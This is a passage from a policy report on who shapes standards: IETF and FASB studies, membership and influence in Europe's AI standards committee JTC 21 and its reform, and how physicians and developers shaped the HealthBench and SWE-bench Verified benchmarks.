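The eight-month estimate may be too high. Only a little more than half of the 7.8 days per point comes from standards getting slower, and the rest comes from other documents getting faster. Simcoe's estimate from standards alone, which doesn't depend on the other documents being a fair comparison, is 4.2 days per point, or about four months in all. When he compared documents from the same working group, the gap grew by 5.4 days per point. Another method, which accounted for authors switching a contested draft from one track to the other, gave 12.3 days. He found a delay in every version of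 the analysis, but its size is uncertain.

Companies fought hardest over internet standards close to the user, such as those for applications, where firms were inventing new products and had the most to gain. They fought little or not at all over routing, where the basic design was already settled.

#### Whether companies took control

Simcoe measured who took part and how long they took, but not who won. Companies could dominate a mailing list and still lose the argument, especially as a chair has to judge when there is consensus. Simcoe doesn't report whom the chairs worked for. Researchers also kept writing drafts. Across the whole period, a quarter had at least one author from a university or non-profit organisation, though 86% had at least one from a company.

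Those academic authors seem to have had a harder time. In the main analysis, having one added about five months to the gap between standards and other documents. Simcoe suggests that academics had less to bargain with, because a company can license a patent cheaply or give way in one committee in return for support in another, while a professor with a single proposal has nothing to trade. That is plausible, but the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant when he compared drafts within the same group.

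Slower agreement isn't necessarily worse. Two more months of argument might produce a better standard, and Simcoe doesn't claim to know whether users lost or gained. But delay gives large firms a reason to go elsewhere, and he thinks it may explain the growing popularity of consortia organised by a handful of companies, such as the one for Bluetooth. People who complain about companies in an open committee run the risk that the companies may leave and write the standard without them.

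### Accounting

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the rules American companies follow when reporting their profits and assets. A private foundation appoints its members. Between 1973 and 2007, the board had at most seven members at a time, and 39 people served in total. *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting* (Allen and Ramanna, 2013) records where each of them had worked just before joining.

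Auditors held a fairly steady share of the seats, averaging about 40%. Nobody from investment banking or investment management sat on the board until about the mid-1990s, but by 2007 people from those industries held two of the seven seats. That left about two seats for everyone else, including company accountants, government officials and academics. Professors may have gained or lost a seat, but they can't have held a majority.

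#### Whether background predicts the rules

Suppose a company bought a warehouse for $1 million in 1985 and could sell it today for perhaps $6 million. The company can prove the first figure with a receipt. The second would be more useful to someone thinking of buying shares in the company, but it depends on a valuer's opinion. Accountants call the first figure more "reliable" and the second more "relevant". Fair-value accounting uses an estimate of today's price.

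Allen and Ramanna expected people from finance to favour relevance, since they use accounts to value companies, and auditors to favour reliability, since they may face lawsuits for approving bad estimates.

To test this, they needed to judge each proposed rule without relying on their own opinion. They collected 908 letters in which the largest audit firms commented on 149 proposals, and scored each letter by how early the firm said that the proposal would make accounts less reliable. A 1,000-word letter scored 0.9 if the firm first said this at word 100, and 0.1 if it first said this at word 900. A letter that never mentioned it scored zero.

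The method is crude but was reasonably accurate. Allen and Ramanna checked 54 of the letters by hand and disagreed with the scores on only five, all of which made the point in different words. They also had two assistants, who didn't know the study's purpose, assess the proposals directly.

On both measures, boards with more members from finance proposed rules that made accounts more relevant and less reliable. A one-standard-deviation increase in the finance members' share was associated with a rise in auditors' complaints about reliability equal to about three-quarters of their average level. Finance members' preference for fair value explains part of this. The main results did not depend on any single member, since they held when any one of the 39 was left out.

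Allen and Ramanna found that a background in auditing predicted nothing, which does not fit the simple theory that people bring their old industry's interests with them. They also tested backgrounds in academia and government, but the results were inconclusive. The sample had only 39 people, so it may have included too few professors to detect an effect.

#### Who chose the members

The finding about finance doesn't prove that bankers changed the rules. Finance became a much bigger part of the economy over these years, and its growing influence could have led to both the new members and the new rules. If the foundation appointed people because they already favoured fair value, it effectively made the decision when it appointed them. Allen and Ramanna say they can't separate these explanations.

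That matters for proposals to reserve seats for practitioners on an AI committee. Even if three members must be evaluators, whoever appoints them can pick three who agree with him.

The dispute over control in accounting is about the treatment of investors, and hardly about academics. Ho reports in *Two former chairman dispute claims* that 34 individuals and organisations wrote in June 2021 to the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the board. They complained that the accounting bodies were too lenient toward businesses and auditors at the expense of investors. Two former chairmen of the board rejected the charge that it ignored investors.

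### What companies say gets results

The IETF and the FASB are unusual, so evidence from more ordinary standards bodies is useful. In 2001 and 2002, the political scientists Büthe and Mattli surveyed standards managers in five industries, from chemicals to medical devices, in the United States and four European countries, and received 1,385 replies. They asked what mattered when a firm succeeded in changing an international standard. The managers rated being involved, and early, as by far the most important factor (Büthe and Mattli, 2010, *Standards for global markets*).

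This is unsurprising given the procedures of ISO and IEC. Committees settle a standard's scope before its details, and they don't return to an earlier stage unless members reject the draft outright. They can also overrule an objection that comes without a technical reason. A patients' group that first objects to the whole approach at the final vote is therefore too late, and it may also lack an engineer who could supply the technical reason. Büthe and Mattli write that groups have to take part in the process to get the standard they want.

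Money explains much of this involvement, but it can't explain all of it. American firms had plenty of money and engineers, yet they were more likely than European firms to say that new international proposals differed from their existing practice. Only 52% of the American firms thought standards should be developed primarily at the international level, compared with 93% of the European firms.

*The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), Büthe and Mattli's summary of their book in The Regulatory Review, says that American interests tend to win in financial rules and European interests in product standards. Büthe and Mattli attribute this to how each side organises standards at home. For product standards, European countries usually have one national body, which passes on news early and sends a single agreed position abroad. The United States has hundreds of competing bodies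 that treat such news as something to sell to their members. In accounting, however, American rule-making is better organised than European. The book draws on surveys of more than 2,000 firms and over 200 interviews.

Firms on one side of the Atlantic do consistently worse than firms on the other, which counts against the rival view that engineers on these committees set aside their employers' interests and behave like scientists looking for the best solution.

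The survey covered only companies, so it doesn't show how a trade union or a professor would fare by getting involved equally early. Firms that care most about a standard probably also attend more and argue harder, which makes attendance look more influential than it is. Even so, the American firms' trouble suggests that nurses or evaluators would need both a seat and an organisation that tells them about a proposal while there is still time to change it, and that can settle their own disagreements first.

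### What pushes control each way

Control probably depends most on who stands to lose money. Büthe and Mattli point out in *The New Global Rulers* that a firm may have to redesign its products or pay a competitor's licence fees to meet an international standard, and that some feel forced to stop making a product. Such a firm will pay an engineer to attend standards meetings for years. If nobody's sales depend on the result, the only people who attend are those whose employers let them come anyway, often including universities. This would explain why researchers ran the early IETF, and why they lost their majority once the internet became a business. It may also help explain the influence of the nurse theorists, since hospitals seldom earned anything from recording a nursing diagnosis.

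On this view, "drift toward academics" can be misleading. Academics may end up controlling a committee without trying to, because nobody else is willing to pay for the time it takes.

A researcher gets professional credit for a publication whether or not anyone adopts it, while a firm mostly benefits if the committee endorses its design. Simcoe's data fit this difference, but only loosely. Academic journals cited the IETF's standards and its other documents at about the same rate, while patents cited the standards about twice as often as the other documents. University authors appeared on 23% of the documents that nobody had to follow, compared with 17% of the standards. Academics may have preferred to publish ideas without a fight, or may have given up on getting them endorsed.

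A long process favours people who are paid while they attend meetings. Two years of drafting is part of the job for a company's standards manager, and a professor can often count it as service to the profession, but a ward nurse has to find someone to cover her shift. Simcoe's results suggest that this could get worse as a field becomes more commercial, because companies' disputes lengthen the process and people who attend at their own expense are the first who can't afford to stay. He didn't test whether they left for that reason.

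Abstraction seems to give theorists an advantage mainly when little money depends on the answer. Nursing's nine patterns fit the usual expectation that abstract work favours theorists, but in accounting, financiers gained seats. Whether a number should be relevant or reliable is a highly abstract question, but the answer affects the reported profits of every large company in America. Similarly, if a definition of "safe" decided which chatbots a hospital could buy, developers would have a strong reason to learn the theory.

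Academics are likely to have the most influence where the work is building a framework or reviewing studies, universities reward it, and no one's product depends on the outcome. Firms are likely to have the most influence where the losing side has to redesign its products, the process is long, and anyone who can pay for the time may join. Where a foundation or an agency appoints the members, the costs of attending matter less and the appointer's views matter more. AI standards look much more like the case that favors firms, so the membership of Europe's AI committee is a useful test of this prediction.

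### How little three fields can prove

These explanations are guesses, and it is easy to find guesses that fit so few cases. There are four possible influences but only three fields, which also differ in many other ways. For example, anyone with an email account can take part in the IETF, while the FASB has seven members. If companies gained more control in one than in the other, the reason could be money, the rules of entry or something nobody has thought of.

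The studies also measured different things. Simcoe counted email domains, Allen and Ramanna counted last employers, and the psychiatric trials measured agreement between diagnoses, which doesn't show who had control. None of them separates theorists from other researchers, so none can directly test the charge that theorists in particular take over. Simcoe's drafts end in 2003 and the accounting proposals in 2007, so either standards body may have changed since.

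These fields are also not a representative sample. They appear here because records existed and someone had a reason to study them, and both are more likely where money is involved. If a small committee of professors had run an obscure classification for thirty years, economists would not study it and nobody would sue over it. If academic drift is common in such committees, this comparison would miss it.

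The comparison can rule out the strongest version of the claim, that every standards body drifts toward academics. The IETF went from half commercial to more than four-fifths commercial in eight years.

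## Who writes Europe's AI standards

If companies gain most influence where the losing side has to redesign its products, they should be strong in JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC that writes Europe's AI standards. Nobody has published an official count of the committee's members to test this against, and the two unofficial counts support opposite conclusions.

CEN and CENELEC set up the committee in June 2021. Its main task is to supply the technical detail for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, which include many used in schools, workplaces and courts. Experts write the drafts in five working groups, while delegations from the national standards bodies take the main decisions and vote. Seven European Commission officials follow the work as observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts but do not vote or write the text.

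### Two counts of one committee

For *Bias baked in* (January 2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who said they worked on JTC 21. It added some people whom colleagues had mentioned in posts and a few from conference profiles, for a total of 143 names.

| Group | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
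| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The group's headline figure was 55%, the combined share of companies and consultancies. The Commission seemed to agree, acknowledging in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry still made up the majority. Thirteen months later, the Commission told the European Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. Its source was a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group had launched in March 2025.

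The two counts may differ because they treat consultants differently. Without the consultants, companies have only 38% of the 143. The academics, civil society members and everyone else come to 65 people, so if they all count as non-industry, they need only seven of the 24 consultants to make up more than half. A freelance consultant might well tick a questionnaire box for "independent". This is a guess, because the Commission doesn't say how the questionnaire defined the word. The two counts may also have reached different people.

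Both the LinkedIn search and the questionnaire have serious gaps. The Commission says the committee has more than 200 registered experts, so the search found at most about 70% of them, and the campaigners couldn't confirm that everyone who claimed to be a member was one. The campaigners see no reason to think that some kinds of members advertise their role more than others, but that seems optimistic, since consultants find clients on LinkedIn and civil servants have less need to. The Commission doesn't say how many experts answered the questionnaire. A trade-union official led the group that sent it, and people who care about inclusiveness may have been the most willing to reply.

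The Commission's first answer doesn't settle the matter either. The Commission had no official figures at the time, and the membership list it could see gives each expert's national standards body but not their employer. The Commission may just have accepted the campaigners' percentages, which were quoted in the question it was answering.

A better questionnaire would still leave the consultants unclassified. Whether a consultant represents industry depends on whether a company such as Amazon pays him to attend, not on which box he ticks. Consultants don't have to declare their clients publicly, so an outsider can't tell which ones represent industry.

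### Who sits behind the national votes

National bodies vote on a finished draft, taking their positions from their mirror committees. A few publish their committee members' names, so Corporate Europe Observatory could count from those lists instead of from LinkedIn. In France, industry held more than half the places on the AI committee, academics and researchers 18%, and civil society 4%. In Britain, whose national body remains a member of CEN and CENELEC, industry also held more than half the places, one in five members was an academic, and two of the 89 came from civil society. The Dutch committee included more branches of Philips than civil society organisations, and 30 of its 52 listed members came from industry.

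This is the best evidence that companies predominate, although it covers only three countries and the campaigners had to decide who counted as industry. It doesn't support the charge that academics take over, since they make up only about a fifth of the French and British committees, though a single count can't show whether the balance is changing. None of the counts has a category for practitioners. An evaluator who tests AI systems for a living would be counted as industry at Philips, a consultant at Deloitte and an academic at a university.

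Long membership lists can also be misleading. An officer on one national AI committee told the campaigners that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. If that is typical, who those five are matters much more than whether companies make up 45% or 55% of the members.

### What helps a large company

A company with offices in several European countries can join the national body in each of them. The campaigners found four current Microsoft employees on JTC 21, four from IBM, four from Huawei and two from Amazon. Most European companies had only one representative, though Europeans made up more than half of the corporate members. Microsoft staff regularly headed at least three national delegations.

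A head of delegation has to present the position the national committee agreed on, so these three could not vote as Microsoft wanted. They could still influence that position before the committee agreed on it. One expert explained that a delegate can abstain in a way that gets others to object, or ask for clarification at the right moment.

Having several delegates probably helps a company most in the working groups, which decide by consensus rather than by counting votes, so a view looks stronger when people from several countries express it. An anonymous expert recalled people from seven countries raising their hands and saying much the same thing, until "you realise they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, also saw an expert defend a comment from a colleague at the same company in another country.

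An organisation that opposes corporate lobbying gathered these accounts in a little over ten interviews, several of them anonymous. The pattern is plausible, but nobody outside the committee can check how often it happens. Under CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct, participants may not reveal who else attended or whom they work for.

Companies may gain more by bringing text that drafters can copy. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, says that drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions, and that a company can then submit its internal AI policy. The closer the standard ends up to that policy, the less the company has to change. A consumer group usually has no such policy to offer. Standards managers similarly told Büthe and Mattli that getting involved early mattered most.

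Europe's AI standards often build on existing international documents. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 had under development in late 2024 were highly similar to ISO/IEC documents. Company employees edited six of the seven ISO/IEC documents with a named editor. The European groups for consumers and workers have no automatic right to join the ISO and IEC committees, and Dornier points out that following the work at both the European and international levels would take twice the resources.

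#### Time and money on the other side

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) has about 55 staff in its secretariat. The equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff oversee its standards work, and 14 to 17 experts sit on technical committees, according to the ETUC's section of *Annex III Organizations* (2026), a CEN and CENELEC presentation for committee officers. The experts cover face masks, emergency-stop buttons and wind turbines as well as AI. Before joining a project, the confederation asks whether it has the resources to stay for several years.

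ETUC calls the system "pay to play" because only companies can earn back the cost of taking part through sales. To affect the vote, ETUC would have to persuade the 34 national bodies, and it doesn't have enough experts to send one to each. It has the right to publish an opinion during the ballot, but it seldom does so and says this right has "limited teeth".

Money wouldn't remove every obstacle. One non-profit expert waited nine months for access to the committee's documents, while some other participants had twenty years' experience of the procedure. The work can also exhaust those who take part. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the committee issued a health and safety paper with advice on managing stress from heavy workloads. The workload must strain company engineers too, but their employers can send a replacement.

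### Grants and positions of responsibility

The EU pays for some of this participation. On average, it gives about €1.37 million a year to the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental group ECOS, €366,000 to ETUC and €1.65 million to Small Business Standards (SBS). The total of roughly €4.2 million has to cover all their work on standards, not just AI. Separate grants help individual experts, academics and small firms take part.

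Some of these organisations also hold positions that a count of members doesn't show. SBS leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment (checking that a system meets the law). The leader of a working group judges when it has reached consensus, so this role probably gives SBS more influence than several ordinary seats would. But SBS doesn't counterbalance industry in every dispute, because its members are small companies, and those that sell AI may want light requirements as much as Microsoft does.

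ETUC and SBS also got JTC 21 to create its inclusiveness group in January 2023. ETUC has led the group from the start, and ANEC later supplied a co-chair. The group publishes a newsletter, surveyed the members and has proposed ways to broaden participation. ANEC has experts in all the working groups. Equinet, a network of equality bodies, and the children's-rights group 5Rights also take part. The Commission says the work involves far more experts in law and fundamental rights than other product-safety work does.

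The committee is unusually open for its field, and even a trade union can speak in every working group. But a multinational can have several representatives in those groups, and can also speak in several national committees before the vote.

### Has any group changed the text?

The best way to measure influence would be to find a requirement that one group demanded, another resisted, and the committee then changed. The closest recorded example is a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages its AI.

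The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. An expert who sat on both the international committee and the European one, JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that American interests, especially large technology companies, pressed hard for ISO/IEC 42001 as the standard for that system. Many companies were likely to prefer it because they could then follow one standard worldwide. A Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001 and was also JTC 21's editor for the European work on it.

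Others objected that it dealt with an organisation's processes, while the AI Act deals with products. The definition of risk was also a problem, because ISO means risk to the organisation, while the AI Act means risk to people's health, safety and rights. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. By the ISO definition, it could weigh the danger of unfairly rejecting disabled applicants against its expected profit from the product. Under the AI Act, the company has to protect the applicants' rights, and its profit can't make up for harming them.

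The committee eventually agreed to go through ISO/IEC 42001 line by line, keeping what fitted the law and changing the rest. The dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. On 14 October 2025, the working group unanimously agreed on a new draft, prEN 18286. In December, ETUC reported that this draft, not ISO/IEC 42001, was expected to become the harmonised standard.

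The companies that wanted ISO/IEC 42001 therefore had the editor, the existing text and probably the most delegates, but they still didn't get what they wanted. This suggests that having the most seats isn't enough to control the rules. It doesn't show that consumers or unions won the argument, because the Commission had ruled the international standard unsuitable. The Commission decides which standards to cite, so the committee had little reason to insist on this one.

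The companies' loss was only partial. In November 2025, CEN and CENELEC put ISO/IEC 42001 out for comment as an ordinary European standard, which firms could use for other purposes. Some of the campaigners' interviewees also suspected, without giving proof, that large companies welcomed the delay because they preferred to keep the work at the international level.

The Commission has also influenced other drafts. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all of them and found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together. Their checklist required tests to be reproducible and requirements to leave no room for arbitrary choices. When the Commission later listed improvements needed in the cybersecurity draft, the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite. The Commission neither votes on the standards nor writes them, but it has had the most visible effect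 on the text because it controls the final stage.

No comparable example has turned up for consumers, trade unions or academics. Civil society members told the campaigners that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights. They may well have been, but nobody has identified a clause that shows it. CEN and CENELEC's announcement of the first approved standard credits ANEC's experts with contributing from the start, but it doesn't identify such a clause either.

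Working drafts, comments and minutes could show who influenced a clause, but CEN and CENELEC's rules keep these documents inside the organisations taking part. ANEC would therefore have difficulty proving that it got a clause changed or that a company got one weakened.

### How the drafts fell behind

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but later moved the deadline to August 2026. In September 2025, the committee's secretariat told national governments that it expected the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. The work was slow, according to its slides in the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), because the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, reaching consensus took time, and many of the experts who had joined were new to drafting standards.

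Wide participation evidently does not guarantee enough people able and willing to write standards. CEN and CENELEC say that JTC 21 has drawn the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation, but the Commission blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. According to ETUC, the draft on datasets still needed more contributions in December 2025, after a plenary meeting with around 200 registered participants.

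The newcomers are not solely to blame for the delay. The argument over ISO/IEC 42001, which the international committee had written before the AI Act, delayed the work by more than a year. The number of participants may also have slowed JTC 21, since Simcoe found that internet standards took longer as more companies took part, but the committee publishes nothing that would let anyone separate this effect from the others.

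#### The small drafting group

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their committees, decided to speed up the work on the standards. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see these drafts "for information and final comments". The boards also allowed the committee to skip the formal vote on a standard if the public enquiry vote was positive.

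Normally, a committee considers the comments from the enquiry and revises the draft before the formal vote. CEN and CENELEC (2025) said that under the new arrangement, the committee would deal with them in the next version instead. Suppose ANEC noticed during the enquiry that a draft let companies put an important warning in small print. If the national bodies voted yes anyway, CEN and CENELEC would publish the standard unchanged. The Commission could refuse to cite it, but otherwise ANEC would have to wait for the next version.

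Choosing people who were already active also favours those who could afford to take part. The group may have included experts from SBS or ANEC, but CEN and CENELEC's announcement doesn't name the members.

Some experts in the working groups objected. ETUC reported their concerns in November without describing them, and said the committee's chair had drawn up an implementation plan that took the concerns into account. CEN and CENELEC defended the decision as exceptional and temporary. They said they had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment, and that the enquiry would stay open to everyone. The Commission backed them at the November plenary.

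There is a good public-interest argument for hurrying. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that companies should not have to follow the AI Act's high-risk rules until standards and other support were available. Under that proposal, every month the committee spent getting the text right would have delayed the law's protection for job applicants and patients. The EU has since set fixed dates for the rules to apply, December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). This gives the committee more time, which weakens the case for skipping a vote.

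The results so far are modest. By December 2025 the committee had a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments. The quality management draft was out for public enquiry, and two drafts on trustworthiness were due to follow in January and February. Working drafts on bias and datasets still hadn't appeared. In February 2026 the Commission said it was concerned about the delay and might issue its own guidance to fill the gaps. CEN and CENELEC approved the first standard later in the year. It isn't clear whether the small drafting group sped any of this up, since the quality management text was finished before the group existed.

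### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025, and she opened an inquiry on 26 September. She investigates EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private bodies, so the inquiry is formally about how the Commission supervises them.

Two judgments by the EU's Court of Justice form the background to the dispute. In 2016 the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and stressed the Commission's duty to monitor how they are made. In 2024 it ruled that the public interest required disclosure of harmonised standards that have legal effects. The campaigners want the same openness while the standards are being written, including disclosure of agendas, minutes, and the experts' employers and clients.

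The Commission replied on 12 February 2026 that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, and that the 2024 ruling therefore doesn't cover drafts or minutes. It added that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also pointed to existing safeguards, such as the public enquiry and the right of governments and the European Parliament to object.

The commercial argument is reasonable to some extent for drafts, since the national bodies sell the finished text. It is much weaker for a list of employers, which they don't sell. If the public can see the minutes only after a standard has become law, or never, it can't find out who shaped the text in time to act on it. Some experts might speak less frankly if their names appeared beside their opinions, but publishing a list of members and their employers, without saying who said what, would avoid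 most of that problem.

Anjinho replied on 30 April 2026 in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026). She accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the committee and what it had done to make the process inclusive, but she was not satisfied on transparency. She noted that the court had taken no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants, so she asked for a meeting before 16 June about whether the Commission has legal means to require more openness. The case page, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2025), still showed no outcome in early October 2026.

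### The proposal of October 2026

The Commission may change the law before the Ombudsman finishes. On 6 October 2026 it proposed revising the EU's 2012 regulation on standards, which covers far more than AI. Lobbying had begun well before then. DIGITALEUROPE represents technology companies, which have done reasonably well under the current rules. Its 2025 paper *A European standardisation system fit for global influence* argued that the core of the regulation worked and that the real problems were in carrying it out.

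The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, asked for more money and easier access for small firms, unions and civil society in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*. The German employers' association BDA complained in *Enhancing employer participation in European standardisation* (2026) that the regulation names workers' representatives but not employers'. Companies already fill many seats, but an engineer who represents a company's products may know nothing about its staff policies.

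The Brussels Times reports that the Commission's proposal would strengthen the duty of European and national standards bodies to ensure that small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities can take part. It would also add transparency and accountability requirements and make standards that support EU law free to read. National bodies would have to cut the cost of participation for small firms, according to Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026).

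The effect of the participation duty will depend on details missing from the first reports. A standards body could meet a weak version by inviting a patients' group to a meeting that the group can't afford to attend. A stronger version would require the body to pay for the group's time and every expert to name their employer or client. None of the reports mentions votes for these groups. They also don't mention practitioners as a separate group, so an evaluator or a nurse would have to take part as a member of another group.

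Other parts of the proposal could make wider participation harder. The Commission wants to cut the average time for producing a standard from six years to four, with binding deadlines. Under time pressure, a committee may hand the drafting to a few people who know the procedure, as JTC 21 has already done. The proposal would also let other standards organisations contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised. AI work could easily be both, and some of those organisations may be company-run consortia. But they might also bring the technical skill that JTC 21 has lacked.

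The Commission also wants the power to limit participation in sensitive areas, case by case, to organisations from the EU or like-minded countries. ABC Color's *Bruselas quiere evitar que China domine el diseño de los estándares técnicos* (2026) links this to competition with China and the United States. If the Commission applied such a limit to AI, it might remove Huawei's delegates, and Microsoft's too if the United States didn't count as like-minded. It would not address the balance between companies and other participants, since more than half of the company representatives on the campaigners' list were European.

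The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, now have to examine the proposal, and either could change it. Until they adopt a new regulation, the 2012 rules continue to apply to JTC 21.

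## What practitioners, users and researchers change in AI tests

AI benchmarks are easier to study than JTC 21's confidential drafts because several benchmark makers have published who wrote the tasks, who checked them and what flaws emerged later. Readers can often tell from these records that a group changed a test, but seldom whether the change improved it.

### Physicians and HealthBench

The nearest real equivalent to the committee's chatbot test is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to measure how well language models handle health conversations. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties worked on it. A language model generated most of the conversations from lists that physicians wrote. OpenAI filtered the results for relevance and realism, then the physicians wrote separate scoring criteria for each conversation. *ClinConsensus* (2026),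 which compares HealthBench with a Chinese benchmark, reports 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation.

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. For the woman with toothache, a physician might set +8 points for asking what else she is taking, and −9 for telling her that a full dose of paracetamol is safe whatever else she has taken (these figures are invented). GPT-4.1, one of OpenAI's own models, then marks each answer against the criteria. Using a model instead of physicians for the marking makes the test quick to run, as the researcher on the committee wanted.

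To check GPT-4.1's marking, OpenAI had physicians mark some answers too, using 34 criteria that several physicians had validated. The criteria covered matters such as whether the chatbot refers emergencies to hospital. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians. Nearly every case had exactly two markers, and the markers disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

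The physicians' agreement is less impressive after allowing for chance. They judged that an answer met the criterion 77% of the time, so two people judging at random in that proportion would agree on about 65% of cases. Correcting for this gives a kappa of roughly 0.36, slightly higher than the DSM-5 trials found for major depression. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. A model could meet this modest standard while being wrong in many of the cases where physicians disagree.

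#### Why the physicians disagreed

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts to differences between physicians, such as how strictly they mark, and 15.8% to differences between criteria. The remaining 82% depends on the particular case. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual marking habits reduced the rate of disagreement by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so OpenAI couldn't have resolved the disagreement by replacing a few of its markers.

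The doctors who did the marking apparently disagreed more when they had to guess at the patient's situation than when the medical question was hard. Other physicians had labelled some of the conversations by what was uncertain about them. Markers disagreed in 28% of cases where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous. They disagreed in 13% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain, the same rate as where nothing was uncertain.

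This supports the compromise between the nurse and the researcher on cases that divide the raters, which was to add the missing facts, such as the neighbour who could look after the children. But the criteria that caused the most disagreement, at 30%, were about whether the chatbot asked for missing context. The nurse most wanted to test that, and adding the facts would make it impossible. Missing information also explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may come from individual physicians being inconsistent, but none of them marked the same case twice, so nobody can tell how much.

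#### What critics found

*GAPS* (2025) argues that the people who wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria did not explain why one point matters more than another or link the criteria to medical evidence. It promotes a rival benchmark, in which software generates the criteria from official guidelines. Mutisya and colleagues, whom Borgohain and Mariathas cite, suggest that relying on expert opinion instead of guidelines may also increase disagreement.

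*Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) found few contradictions between official guidelines and the criteria in HealthBench Professional, a later and separate set of 1,135 criteria. A language model did most of the sorting and people verified its work. Of the 985 clinical criteria, 881 had support in an authoritative guideline, 67 concerned something the guideline didn't mention, and 28 contradicted it. The critics are right that a reader can't see where a criterion came from, but these results suggest that physicians' opinions seldom strayed from the guidelines in this set.

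The same check set aside 150 criteria as "not clinical", including those about formatting and asking for context. The nurse's question about the cold-and-flu sachets would probably have been set aside too. A guideline can confirm the maximum dose of paracetamol, but it may not cover whether a chatbot should ask a stranger what other medicines she has. A test with criteria generated only from guidelines could therefore omit the part that depends most on practitioners.

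Practitioners' approval can also look more informative than it is. To adapt HealthBench for Japan, a language model drafted criteria, one Japanese physician selected and edited them, and two others reviewed the remaining criteria. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) reports that the two reviewers gave the same verdict on 93.7% of the criteria, yet their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was close to zero because both approved nearly everything and rarely objected to the same criterion. *JHealthBench-L* sensibly treats this as a sign that the first physician had done a good job, not as proof that the reviewers would agree if they worked independently. The result also shows that practitioners who review criteria at the end of the process may change very little.

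HealthBench records in great detail what physicians think a good answer contains. But physicians wrote all its criteria, so there is no version written without them for comparison. It also has no criteria written by patients, who would have to understand the answers. None of these studies compares its scores with what happened to people who followed a chatbot's advice.

### Software developers and SWE-bench Verified

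SWE-bench tests whether an AI model can repair real software. Its problems come from 12 public projects written in the programming language Python. Each problem is a fault that somebody reported and a programmer fixed. The model is given the report and the code, but not the tests that accompanied the original fix, and must write its own repair. It passes if the repair satisfies those tests and doesn't break anything else.

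A programmer usually writes such tests to check one particular fix, and other good fixes may fail them. One report was about a program that ignored a setting. The test required the program to display, word for word, a warning that the project's members had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see. A model could therefore solve the reported problem and still fail the test.

For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench problems. Three developers rated each problem on how vague its description was and how likely its tests were to reject a valid fix. If any of the three reported a serious fault, OpenAI discarded the problem. The developers flagged 38.3% of the problems for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI discarded 68.3% in all, and 500 of the remaining problems became SWE-bench Verified.

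GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on the new one. The rise could have come from removing the hard problems, so OpenAI grouped the problems by how long the developers thought a repair would take. Scores also rose within these groups, most clearly for the easier problems. This is consistent with the developers having removed problems nobody could fairly solve, and it is better evidence that the test improved than HealthBench provides. It isn't conclusive, because the same developers estimated the difficulty.

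#### The audit of 2026

By early 2026 the best models were solving about 80% of SWE-bench Verified, and progress had slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the models were responsible for the remaining failures. OpenAI staff picked the 138 problems that o3, an earlier model, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

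In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too narrow. One problem, for example, could be solved only by creating a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once, so the tests checked all three, but the description mentioned only one. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

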